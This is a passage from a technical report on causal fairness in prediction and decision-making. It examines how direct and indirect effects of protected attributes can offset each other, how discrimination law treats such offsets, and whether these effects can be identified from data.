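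Level 2 assumes that a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge, helps produce the recorded scores and that the attribute does not influence it. For each student, the algorithm draws several plausible values of this variable, given the student's scores, race and sex. It trains a predictor on those values. For a new student, it draws values in the same way and averages the predictions.

Level 3 assumes that each score is the sum of a part due to the attribute and a remainder. It uses the remainder, which is the corrected score from the university example.

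Levels 2 and 3 both rely on offsetting effects. If two students have the same scores but, under the model, race lowered one student's scores, that student's estimated knowledge is higher. With linear equations and normally distributed errors, this direct effect of race on the estimate exactly offsets its indirect effect through the scores. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that such predictors depend on "particular ways of balancing the observables".

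Their law school experiment shows why designers may have little choice. With every recorded score ruled out, Level 1 had nothing to work with, so both of their fair predictors were of the offsetting kind. The errors below, which include those of a predictor that simply leaves out race and sex, are for the 20% of students whom they kept out of the training data:

| Predictor of first-year grades | Root mean squared error |
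|---|---|
| All variables, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Scores without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Level 3: remainders of the scores | 0.918 |
| Level 2: estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are about 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. When Kusner and colleagues changed students' race in the Level 2 model, the predictions of both unfair predictors shifted. This check measures only the total effect, so a predictor with large effects that cancel out would pass it, just as one with no effects would.

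### The Fair Prediction Theorem

Plečko and Bareinboim prove a related result for demographic parity, which they call the Fair Prediction Theorem. It concerns linear models that fit the standard fairness model, with a protected attribute that has two values and coefficients drawn at random between −1 and 1. The learner picks the linear predictor with the smallest squared error among those with no gap between the group averages. The theorem has two conclusions:

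- The direct, indirect and spurious effects of this predictor are all exactly zero with probability zero.
- For any number of confounders and mediators, there is some tolerance ε such that all three effects are within ε of zero in at most a quarter of the models.

The proof starts from the fact that the group gap of a linear predictor is a weighted sum. Let the vector a hold the true coefficients of the outcome's equation, let c hold the difference between the groups in the average of each input, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of the inputs. The best predictor with no gap has the coefficients

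$$
\hat a = a - \frac{c^\top a}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\,\Sigma^{-1} c.
$$

The coefficient on X is the direct effect. Setting it to zero gives a polynomial equation in the model's coefficients, and the solutions form a surface with no volume. The same argument made cancellation seem negligible, but here it implies that a learner that only has to make the effects sum to zero will almost never make each effect zero.

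In the university example, which has no confounders, the predictor in the theorem is again the corrected score, multiplied by β. With confounders, a predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose group membership lowers the score by 6 points, and a confounder such as region accounts for the other 4 points of the gap. Adding 10 points to the group's scores closes the gap, but the direct effect is then 10, the indirect effect −6 and the spurious effect −4. The direct and indirect effects sum to a total effect of 4, so the predictor fails the counterfactual fairness test. The Level 3 predictor in the law school experiment would have the same problem if race shared a cause with the scores, because it also subtracts the whole group difference.

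The theorem does not cover counterfactual fairness, so for that criterion this report relies on the derivation in the university example. The theorem also gives little information about the size of the effects, because the tolerance ε could be tiny and the proof does not yield a usable value. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore estimated the probabilities by simulation for five confounders and five mediators. Like the faithfulness argument, the theorem gives no weight to models in which an arrow is missing. If the attribute has no influence on the mediators or the outcome, and no association with the confounders, there is nothing for training to offset. Plečko and Bareinboim expect similar results outside linear models but have not proved them.

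### Fair predictors on the COMPAS data

They tested the idea on the COMPAS data with a baseline and three well-known methods that aim for demographic parity. The baseline was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with no fairness constraint. The other three were:

- **Reweighing** gives the training cases different weights, so that race and reoffending are unrelated in the weighted data. They used it with logistic regression.
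- **Reductions** builds a limit on the group gap into the training itself, again with logistic regression.
- **Reject-option classification** leaves the random forest's training alone and then sets a separate threshold for each racial group.

All three methods greatly reduced the gap between white and non-white defendants, but they did not remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects, which Plečko and Bareinboim chart with bootstrap confidence intervals. The result fits the theorem and extends it beyond linear models, although it comes from one dataset and one version of each method.

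The reject-option method shows most clearly how an offset arises, because it closes the gap by adding a direct effect of race. Suppose the threshold for "high risk" is 0.5 for one group and 0.6 for the other. Two defendants with a predicted risk of 0.55, one from each group, then get different labels because of their race.

Changing the data can also create an indirect effect. In another example by Plečko and Bareinboim, a firm hires the half of its applicants who interview well. Of the rest, it hires men with high test scores and women with low ones. Gender does not influence the scores, so there is no indirect effect, and the firm hires 75% of both men and women. The firm then makes the smallest changes to the women's records that give their scores and hiring results the same joint distribution as the men's. Gender is now unrelated to everything else in the altered records. But the changes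 lower the scores of exactly those women who had high scores and did not get the job, so the new scores depend on both gender and the interview. People whom the firm treats as men have a 75% chance of getting the job, but this would fall to 62.5% if they had the altered scores they would have had as women.

### When a score becomes a decision

Effects that cancel out in a score may no longer cancel when someone uses the score to make decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a university where social pressure lowers women's SAT results by 1 point. Women who still do well on the SAT receive extra encouragement and gain 2 points on the later admission exam. If the applicants were men, their exam results would be spread evenly between 1 and 2. If they were women, half would score between 0 and 0.5 and the other half between 2.5 and 3. The average is 1.5 in both cases, so the average indirect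 effect is zero for a predictor that adds a constant to the exam result.

If the university admits everyone with a result above 1.75, it accepts 50% of women and 25% of men. The effects offset each other on average but not for each applicant, and a threshold can turn equal averages into unequal admission rates. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that a decision based on a fair score is also fair if the decision rule is linear or if the effect on the score is zero for every individual. The corrected test score meets the second condition, so the effects still offset each other under any threshold.

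### Constraining each effect separately

One remedy is to train with separate constraints on the direct, indirect and spurious effects instead of a single constraint on their sum, the group gap. Plečko and Bareinboim do this and prove that the resulting predictor has none of the three effects under the standard fairness model.

This can substantially reduce accuracy. In the university example, it would mean giving up the test. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measured the loss on the COMPAS data using AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. Removing the indirect effect lowered AUROC by around 12% and the group gap by 5%. Removing the spurious effect lowered them by about 6% and 3%. Removing the direct effect left AUROC almost unchanged. An offset avoids much of this loss because it keeps the information in the mediators.

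Separate constraints also allow offsets within the indirect effect, like the one at the firm that paid for both performance and experience. Training can produce these too. If group membership lowered one test score by 10 points and raised another by 5, a learner could keep using both tests and cancel the effect by giving the second twice the weight of the first.

Recent studies offer only partial evidence on how common these offsets are. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) found that a counterfactual approach reduced unfairness on all of its datasets, by its chosen metrics. In one of its estimated causal models, gender influences study time, which influences students' first grade of the year. A counterfactually fair predictor that used this grade would have to offset gender's effect through it, and a good overall result does not show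 whether a direct effect of gender provided the offset.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effects separately in four language models and three real-world settings. In its main example, an analyst asks a model to write stories about job applicants of a given sex and age. The analyst can remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep those that pass through education. Because this method targets the individual effects, it does not show what happens when a learner only has to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The evidence that training produces offsets in that case is still mainly mathematical.

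## Is it unfair when one effect offsets another?

The start-up that overpays men and the university that corrects test scores for poor schooling both have a total effect of zero, by the same algebra. Yet few people would defend the start-up's offset, while many would defend the university's.

### The same equations in two offices

If ten points on the university's test count as one unit, both cases follow

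$$
W = -X + U, \qquad Y = X + W
$$

once we leave out the random part of the salary. Only the meaning of the symbols differs:

| | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Men | Members of a group that mostly attends poor schools |
| W | Performance at work | Test score |
| −X in the first equation | Men perform worse by 1 | Poor schooling costs members 1 |
| X in the second equation | The executive's bias adds 1 for men | The admissions office adds 1 for members |
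| Direct, indirect and total effect | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |

Measuring the effects separately would reveal the offset in each office, but the results would be the same for both, so they would not show which office imposes a penalty and which provides a remedy.

Telling the two cases apart requires specifying the quantity M that the decision is meant to reward. The start-up says it pays for performance, so M = W and Y − M = X, and men receive 1 more than their performance warrants. If the university wants to reward the ability that applicants would have shown after equal schooling, then M = U and Y − M = 0. But if it wants to reward applicants' present preparation, then M = W, as at the start-up, and the extra points are a bonus for belonging to a group. Two people can therefore agree on the whole causal model and still disagree about whether the extra points are fair.

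A remedy also has to fit each person. Suppose half of the group went to very poor schools and lost 20 points as a result, while the other half went to good schools and lost nothing. The average loss is still 10 points, so giving every member 10 points brings the average total effect to zero. But the first half remain 10 points behind, and the second half gain 10 points they never lost.

### A separate justification for each effect

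Plečko and Bareinboim hold that each mechanism needs its own justification. In the Berkeley case, they say, a university certainly could not use gender itself, but it might be acceptable to use the department. By the same reasoning, the start-up is unfair because there is no good reason to favour men, even though performance is a good reason to pay women more.

Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, turn this idea into a rule. Under this rule, a direct effect of the protected attribute is never justifiable. An indirect effect is justifiable if its path includes at least one "explaining" variable, such as a record of community service, but not if the only mediators are "proxies", such as a home address.

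This rule gives a sensible answer for the start-up and a questionable one for the university. Group membership affects the test score through poor schooling, and most universities would regard the score as an explaining variable. Under the rule, the 10 points lost to poor schooling would then count as fair, and the 10 points the office adds to compensate would count as unfair. Binkyte and colleagues also write that a zero causal effect indicates the absence of discrimination. If they mean the total effect, both offices would count as free of discrimination, even the one with the biased executive.

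The university example shows a problem with judging each effect entirely on its own. Nobody would defend adding 10 points for a group that had suffered no disadvantage. The indirect effect is the justification for the direct effect, so the two have to be considered together. Requiring a justification for each effect is therefore a better principle than requiring each unjustified effect, taken alone, to be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim's method allows for considering the effects together, since it reports both numbers and leaves the question of justification to lawyers, ethicists and policymakers.

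### The case for judging the sum

Someone who thinks every path from the attribute is unjust has a good reason to look only at the total effect. If group membership should make no difference to an applicant's prospects, the fair result for each person is the one they would have had outside the group. A total effect of zero for every individual means that everyone gets that result. Courts reason similarly when they award damages, which restore a victim's position without undoing the injury. Requiring both effects to be zero would forbid the compensation and force the university to stop using the test.

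Kusner and colleagues accept that some paths can be fair. Their supplement discusses a version of the Berkeley case in which women apply to more competitive courses and gender has no other influence on admission. They judge women's higher rejection rate acceptable if the choice of course is under the applicant's control. They suggest that one could then say gender is not a protected attribute for this decision. If gender also affects admission directly, their path-dependent definition removes the direct influence but leaves the influence through choice of course. The total effect is therefore the right measure only after someone has judged all the paths unfair.

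Silva makes the same point about the start-up. A designer who is unhappy with a prediction that ignores gender's effect on performance should not have chosen to remove that effect. He also finds it odd to predict salaries, and would instead predict performance and set pay by a transparent rule. He says the decision whether to allow gender in the equation for an existing outcome needs a justification specific to the problem. His view on this is closer to Plečko and Bareinboim's than the tone of their dispute suggests.

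Silva defends compensation most clearly with an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, in which a law school applicant has a disability that halves her study time. They worry that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that she would rank at least as high as anyone with the same score and no disability. Suppose she and an applicant without the disability both scored 60, but she would have scored 70 without it and the other applicant would have scored 50 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two possible scores gives her 65 and the other applicant 55.

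This works only if the causal model contains the right penalty. If only exceptional people with the disability apply, their average score may equal everyone else's. A model fitted to applicants alone could then show no effect of the disability, and the predictor would add nothing. Its calculated total effect would be zero, but the applicant would receive no compensation for her lost study time. Silva proposes building into the model the assumption that the disability never raises a score, which guarantees the direction of the correction but not its size.

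Another objection, which Silva considers more fundamental, is that correcting a prediction does not change the applicant's circumstances. A student held back by poor schooling or prejudice may face the same obstacles after admission, and a business owner may still lose customers to prejudice after getting a loan. He asks whether such a decision helps the person. He replies that institutions should share the cost of failure, for example through charity funds, tax incentives for banks or easy transfers between university courses. Kusner and colleagues add that fairer lending could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women, which might in time weaken the prejudice.

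These arguments support the university's offset but not the start-up's. The executive could say that the bias restores what men lost only if men performed worse because of some injustice. Even when both paths are unjust, a total effect of zero shows only that the person did not end up worse off, not that every decision-maker acted rightly. If one manager marks women down out of contempt and another marks the same women up by the same amount out of favouritism, the women lose nothing, but both managers still judge people by gender.

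### Is schooling an effect of group membership or part of it?

Everything so far assumes that we can separate the attribute from its mediators. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny this, arguing that social categories lack the modularity that causal models require. Modularity means that we can change one mechanism without changing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's first example is religion. Going to Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, though a diagram might show them as its effects. If all Catholics replaced Mass with Saturday services at a temple, the category would no longer mean what it does today. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is similar, because part of what it means to be a woman in our society is being steered away from mathematics. An analyst who asks how a university would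 treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men is therefore asking about a world in which sex means something else, and may learn little about discrimination in this one.

If they are right, the university has no separate effects of 10 and −10 to compare, because worse schooling is part of what it is to belong to the group. The same objection applies to the total effect, which also depends on changing the attribute and letting distinct effects follow.

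Some critics respond by replacing race with something narrower that an experimenter can change, such as a decision-maker's perception of race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the assumption of modularity by using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep all the equations and trace any change back to different background conditions.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that social facts partly constitute race but still treat race as a cause. They compare race to colour. A bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody can make the object blue without changing its shade, but redness can still be a cause. We need two models, one for shades and one for colours, and a rule that maps each shade to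 a colour. Similarly, race can be a summary of lower-level facts such as appearance, ancestry and schooling.

The summary is valid only if it is causally consistent, meaning that changing the low-level facts and then translating the result gives the same answer as changing race directly. Mossé and colleagues also describe a looser condition, which requires the average effect of the constituents to be close to almost all of their individual effects.

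Offsetting effects violate even the looser condition. Suppose the group's constituents include how the office classifies an applicant and what schooling the applicant received. Changing the classification alone adds 10 points, and changing the schooling alone subtracts 10. The average is zero, which is close to neither effect. A single "effect of group membership" is therefore too coarse a summary for this university, so an analyst has to examine the constituents. The reply thus preserves the comparison between the two effects, though it no longer needs an arrow from group membership to schooling.

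Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument also helps explain why the same algebra can describe a penalty in one office and a remedy in another. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks the special wrongness of sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Giving extra points to people with attached earlobes would be equally arbitrary, whereas giving them to a group that schools have failed responds to the pattern that makes membership of that group matter.

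### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US courts have dealt with offsets for decades, mostly under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. It forbids disparate treatment, and it forbids disparate impact unless the employer can show business necessity. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

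Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct effect and disparate impact to the indirect and spurious effects. The match is useful but loose:

- **Motive.** An employer who rejects applicants from certain districts in order to exclude a racial group commits disparate treatment, even though the effect passes through a mediator. Conversely, a direct effect in the data may come from a neutral factor that nobody recorded.
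- **The cause in question.** In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff must show that the employer's or lender's policy causes the gap between groups. The plaintiff need not show that race causes anyone's outcome. The bank that favoured the north of the city could therefore face such a claim under lending law, even though the total effect of race on its decisions was zero.
- **Several motives.** Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Pearl's direct effect is at best an incomplete account of Title VII. Since 1991, a plaintiff has needed to show only that sex or race was "a motivating factor". If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court cannot award damages or reinstatement, but the employer has still broken the law.

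The third point matters most here because it means a decision can be unlawful even if the person would have received the same decision without the prejudice.

Courts also use a "but-for" test, which can seem to measure the total effect. Mossé and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's description of the test in Bostock v. Clayton County (2020): change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. For a woman at the start-up, the test exposes the bias only if her performance stays fixed when her gender changes. In disparate treatment cases, courts often use a comparison with a "similarly situated" person, which favours holding her performance fixed.

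In Bostock, the Court also rejected offsets between people. It imagined an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine. The employer may treat the two groups about equally, but it has discriminated against two individuals and so doubled its liability. By the same reasoning, the two managers who each hired only one sex would both be discriminating.

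### Equal totals in court

Bence v. Detroit Health Corporation (1983) closely resembles the start-up example. A chain of health spas paid its female managers a lower commission rate than its male managers. The company argued that the two groups still earned about the same in total, because women's memberships sold better. The federal appeals court ruled against it under the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires equal rates of pay for equal work. Another appeals court took the same view in Sempowich v. Tactile Systems Technology (2021). It reasoned that if equal total pay were enough, an employer could pay a woman $10 an hour and a man $20, provided that she worked twice as many hours.

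The spa company had set its rates to match the difference in sales, which shows that an offset can track a gap without being a remedy. The university's correction would also shrink if the schooling gap shrank, but it corrects a disadvantage, whereas the spa company cancelled the reward for higher sales. The Equal Pay Act also forbids employers to comply by cutting anyone's pay rate. If a court applied the Act to the start-up, the firm would have to raise women's pay by 1, and women would then earn 1 more than men on average.

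Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978) concerned an offset that was accurate only on average. Women live longer than men on average, so a pension with equal monthly payments costs more for women as a group. The department made women contribute about 15% more than men. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, because the statute protects individuals, and the many women who do not live longer than the average man paid more without getting anything extra in return.

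Connecticut v. Teal (1982) extended this reasoning to disparate impact. A state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam, and then chose among those who passed:

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

Among those who passed, the agency promoted 42% of Black candidates and 17% of white ones. The second stage more than offset the first, and the state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities, and promoting 11 Black candidates did not help those the exam had excluded.

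Justice Powell objected in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so a court should look at the result for the group. He also saw that an employer could get around the ruling by merging the exam with everything else in one overall decision, leaving a plaintiff only the overall result to challenge. The 1991 amendments partly address this. A plaintiff must normally identify the particular practice that causes the impact, but if the elements of a process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat them as one practice. Teal therefore firmly supports judging each step when the step is a pass-or-fail barrier, but gives less support when a single score combines many inputs, as an algorithm's score usually does.

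The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for pay in Barber v. Guardian Royal Exchange (1990). Mr Barber lost his job at 52. Under his employer's scheme, a woman of that age would have received an immediate pension, but he received a cash payment and had to wait for his pension. The Court held that equal pay applies to each element of remuneration, not just to the whole package. It reasoned that if national judges had to add up and compare every kind of benefit, they would find it hard to review pay, and the right to equal pay would be much less effective.

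This reasoning would clearly apply to the start-up if it paid a performance bonus of W and a separate allowance of X for men. It is less clear that it applies to a bias within a single salary figure, because Barber divides pay into contractual elements, not causal effects.

### Remedies that use the attribute

Courts have mostly refused to excuse a discriminatory part of a decision because the overall outcome is equal. This rule protects the women at the start-up, but it may also bar the university's correction.

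If the group in the university example is racial, US law now forbids the extra points. In Gratz v. Bollinger (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a system at the University of Michigan that gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), it rejected race-conscious admissions more broadly. Since 1991, Title VII has also explicitly prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. A counterfactually fair predictor that subtracts a group's effect from a hiring test adjusts scores in this way.

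The law allows some remedies. In Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a county to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75, because women held none of the 238 jobs in the category and sex was one of several factors. But in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), it ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' exam because white candidates had done much better. The Court said an employer may take such a step only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

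A university can also attach the correction to the schooling instead of the group. Let S be 1 for anyone who attended a poor school, and let

$$
W = U - 10S, \qquad \hat Y = W + 10S.
$$

Group membership affects S but does not appear in the formula for Ŷ, so its direct effect is zero. Its two indirect effects, through the score and through the added points, cancel for every applicant. This correction also avoids the earlier problem with members who went to good schools, because they receive no points. It is legally safer, but not entirely safe. In the Harvard opinion, the Supreme Court warned universities against doing indirectly what they may not do directly, and in July 2025 the US Attorney General told recipients of federal money that neutral criteria are unlawful if they serve as stand-ins for race.

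EU law is more open to compensation. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, one of the directives Regoli and colleagues list, covers education as well as employment and lets member states adopt measures to "compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin". The Court of Justice still sets limits. In Abrahamsson (2000), a case about Swedish professorships, it rejected a rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex to a better-qualified one.

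### US enforcement since 2025

In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over for promotion in favour of a lesbian colleague and then given her job to a gay man. Because she belonged to a majority group, the appeals court had required her to show additional "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII gives every individual the same protection. The ruling means that a man or a white applicant who loses out because of a remedial adjustment faces the same burden of proof as anyone else, although the case did not concern offsets or disparate impact.

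Federal policy on disparate impact changed in the same year. An April 2025 executive order set a goal of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, told its staff to close pending cases based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.

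An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so employees can still bring a claim like the one in Teal themselves. University applicants are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. That left enforcement to the agencies that are now withdrawing from it.

The federal government therefore no longer gives the two halves of an offset the same attention. At the start-up, the bias in favour of men remains a clear case of disparate treatment, and removing it would leave women with the higher pay their work earns. At the university, federal agencies have reason to challenge the 10 points the admissions office adds, but not the 10 points poor schooling takes away. If the university drops the correction and keeps the test, the total effect of group membership goes from zero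 to −10.

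## Can these effects be computed from data?

An auditor usually has records of past decisions but not the equations behind them. An effect is identifiable if the records and the stated causal assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Plečko and Bareinboim define this by comparing models. Let φ be the effect and V the recorded variables. The effect is identifiable if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions,

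$$
P^{M_1}(V) = P^{M_2}(V) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(M_1) = \phi(M_2).
$$

An effect is therefore not identifiable if two models satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same distribution of records but give different values for the effect. The definition assumes that this distribution is known exactly, so a larger sample would not make the effect identifiable.

### What the standard fairness model allows

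Under the standard fairness model, one can compute the direct, indirect and total effects for the whole population, for one gender, and for people who share the same confounders. For the group with gender x, the direct effect is

$$
\sum_{z,w} \left[\, P(y \mid x_1, z, w) - P(y \mid x_0, z, w) \,\right] P(w \mid x_0, z)\, P(z \mid x).
$$

Each factor is a rate that an analyst can count in the records:

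- The bracket compares men and women who have the same confounders and mediators.
- P(w | x₀, z) is the share of women with confounders z who have mediators w. It uses women's mediators because the direct effect keeps the mediators that people would have had as women.
- P(z | x) is the share of the group with confounders z. Setting x to x₀ gives the effect among women, and replacing this factor with P(z) gives the natural direct effect.

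At the start-up that favoured younger men and older women, the bracketed term in the formula is 20 points for younger applicants and −20 for older ones, whether or not they have a PhD. About 59% of the women are young, so the formula uses only the records to give the same 3.5 points as before.

This works because the model allows no hidden link between gender, mediators and outcome among people with the same confounders. Men with a certain education therefore show how women with that education would have fared if the firm had treated them as men. The same reasoning gives the other two parts of the gap:

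$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{indirect} &= \sum_{z,w} P(y \mid x_1, z, w)\left[P(w \mid x_1, z) - P(w \mid x_0, z)\right]P(z \mid x_0)\\
\text{spurious} &= \sum_{z} P(y \mid x_1, z)\left[P(z \mid x_1) - P(z \mid x_0)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows among the confounders, or among the mediators, make no difference to these values.

The formulas need some overlap between the groups. In the country where every man has a certain certificate and no woman does, there are no data on how the firm treats men without one, so the formulas can't be used to compute the direct effect, which depends on that treatment.

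When there are many features, most combinations occur only once or twice, and counting no longer works. Plečko and Bareinboim instead combine a model that predicts the outcome with one that predicts a person's group from their features. For a simple average, such as the hiring rate if everyone were a man, the estimate is right in large samples if either model is right. They fit the models on one part of the data and apply them to another, which limits the effect of overfitting. The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes in the diagram.

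### A twin of the pay model

Counterfactual fairness asks about people with particular recorded mediators, and here the formulas fail. Plečko and Bareinboim show this by changing one equation of the pay model:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Original:}\quad & W = -X + U_W\\
\text{Twin:}\quad & W = -X + (-1)^X U_W
\end{aligned}
$$

Both models use the salary equation Y = X + W + U_Y and the same performance equation for women. For men, the twin replaces U_W with −U_W. Since U_W is normally distributed around 0, U_W and −U_W have the same distribution, so men's performance has the same distribution in both models. The twin has the same causal diagram as the original and produces the same records.

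Take a man whose performance is 2 and whose U_Y is 0. He earns 3 in both models.

| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| His U_W | 3 | −3 |
| His performance as a woman | 3 | −3 |
| His salary as a woman | 3 | −3 |
| Change in salary from woman to man | 0 | 6 |

In the twin, the change is −2U_W for every employee. The original model satisfies counterfactual fairness on both the unit-level and population-level readings, while the twin violates it on both. No amount of data can show which model is true.

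The twin is odd, since the best male performers would have been the worst female ones. But less extreme cases cause the same problem. Suppose each person's performance as a man and their performance as a woman are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Every value of ρ fits the records equally well. For men with a performance of 2, the average change in salary is 3(1 − ρ), which is 0 in the original (ρ = 1), 3 if the two performances are unrelated (ρ = 0), and 6 in the twin (ρ = −1).

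In both models, the executive's bias produces a direct effect of 1 for every employee, the average indirect effect is −1 and the average total effect is 0. An auditor with the records and the diagram could therefore tell that the firm favours men, but not whether it satisfies counterfactual fairness.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this problem arises whenever the attribute affects the outcome through a mediator. The total effect among people with the same mediators is then not identifiable, even with a complete diagram and no hidden confounding. Computing it would require knowing how the mediators each person would have as a man relate to those they would have as a woman, but we can observe only one set for each person.

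Their theorem extends this to direct effects that condition on mediators, but that is slightly too broad. For a woman, the recorded mediator already is the one she has as a woman, so the direct effect among women with the same features is just the bracket in the formula above. Bhadane and colleagues use the same step in their proofs about Berkeley. The table shows what is computable under the standard fairness model:

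| People in each average | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Yes | Yes |
| People of the same gender | Yes | Yes |
| People with the same confounders | Yes | Yes |
| People with the same gender, confounders and mediators | Yes, if it keeps their actual mediators | No |
| One individual | No | No |

More powerful measures thus tend to need stronger assumptions. One such assumption is that people keep their rank, so the best male performers would also have been the best female ones. This rules out the twin, but researchers cannot test it from records. Kusner and colleagues instead require the analyst to supply the full causal model. Plečko and Bareinboim object that, for past decisions, this means knowing what went on in the decision-maker's mind. The objection applies less to a designer, who knows the predictor's formula and has to guess only how the attribute affects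 its inputs.

### When the records omit a common cause

The standard fairness model allows a hidden common cause of the attribute and the confounders, but no others. Plečko and Bareinboim work out what happens if there is another one:

| Hidden common cause of | Total and spurious effects | Direct and indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mediators and outcome | Computable | Not computable |
| Attribute and mediators | Not computable | Not computable |
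| Confounders and mediators | Not computable | Not computable |
| Confounders and outcome | Not computable | Not computable |
| Attribute and outcome | Not computable | Not computable |

A more detailed diagram of the individual mediators and confounders can sometimes make it possible to compute the effects from data, but not when the hidden cause links the attribute to the outcome.

The first row matters for university admissions. In the department model, the sciences admit 80% of applicants and the arts 10%, regardless of gender. Suppose that half the men and half the women have a technical skill that the university can see but the records omit. Everyone with the skill applies to the sciences. Among those without it, 40% of the men and none of the women apply to the sciences. The sciences admit 90% of skilled men, 55% of unskilled men and 80% of skilled women. The arts still admit 10%.

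Five sevenths of the men who apply to the sciences are skilled, so the overall rate for these men is 80%, the same as for women. The records are identical to those of the department model. But a skilled woman's chance is 10 points lower than a skilled man's, and the average direct effect is 5 points instead of 0. The total effect is 14 points in both models, but only 9 of those points are indirect in this one.

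### The Berkeley data with a hidden confounder

The statistician William Kruskal raised this kind of objection in an exchange with Peter Bickel, who co-wrote the original Berkeley study. Kruskal gave the applicant's state of residence as an example of a hidden factor. Bhadane and colleagues say that later work on the case largely ignored the problem, so they tested the data with and without a hidden cause of both department choice and admission.

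Without one, the test is whether admission is independent of sex within each department. If it clearly is not, sex directly influences admission. The Berkeley data pass this test, but that alone does not prove fairness, because a department whose decisions followed the earlier coin model would also pass.

With a hidden cause, even a fair university could have unequal rates within departments, so a different test is necessary. Suppose sex has no direct influence. Each applicant then has one result in department w, whether they apply as a man or as a woman. The people who would apply there as women and get in cannot be the same people who would apply there as men and fail. The two shares therefore cannot add up to more than 100%. This must hold with the sexes swapped as well, so

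$$
P(W = w, Y = 1 \mid x) + P(W = w, Y = 0 \mid x') \le 1
$$

for every department and both orders of the sexes. These are Pearl's instrumental-variable inequalities. Bhadane and colleagues prove that if the records satisfy them, some model without direct discrimination could have produced the records.

They used the extract covering Berkeley's six largest departments and drew a million sets of admission and application rates that were plausible given the data. None violated the inequalities. They concluded that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable".

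The million passes are not strong evidence of fairness, because with these application patterns the test could not have detected any amount of discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues report that every sum was below 0.4. For each department, the two sums add up to the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did, so that total must be below 0.8. Even if a department had admitted every man and rejected every woman, neither of its sums would have reached 1.

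The range of possible effects shows the same thing. If everyone applied to department w, the effect of being a man instead of a woman would lie between

$$
P(w, Y{=}1 \mid x_1) + P(w, Y{=}0 \mid x_0) - 1
\quad\text{and}\quad
1 - P(w, Y{=}0 \mid x_1) - P(w, Y{=}1 \mid x_0).
$$

For each Berkeley department, this range extends beyond 60 percentage points in both directions. Its width is 200 points minus both the percentage of men and the percentage of women who applied there, so it would be narrow enough to show that an effect is small only if nearly everyone applied to the same department.

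Allowing for a hidden cause changes the conclusion more clearly in a second dataset, which covers 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university. The university awarded distinctions to 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women, and the gap remained within academic fields. This shows direct unfairness if nothing hidden influences both field and distinction. If a hidden cause is possible, the data again satisfy the inequalities, so they cannot establish whether there is direct unfairness.

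### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

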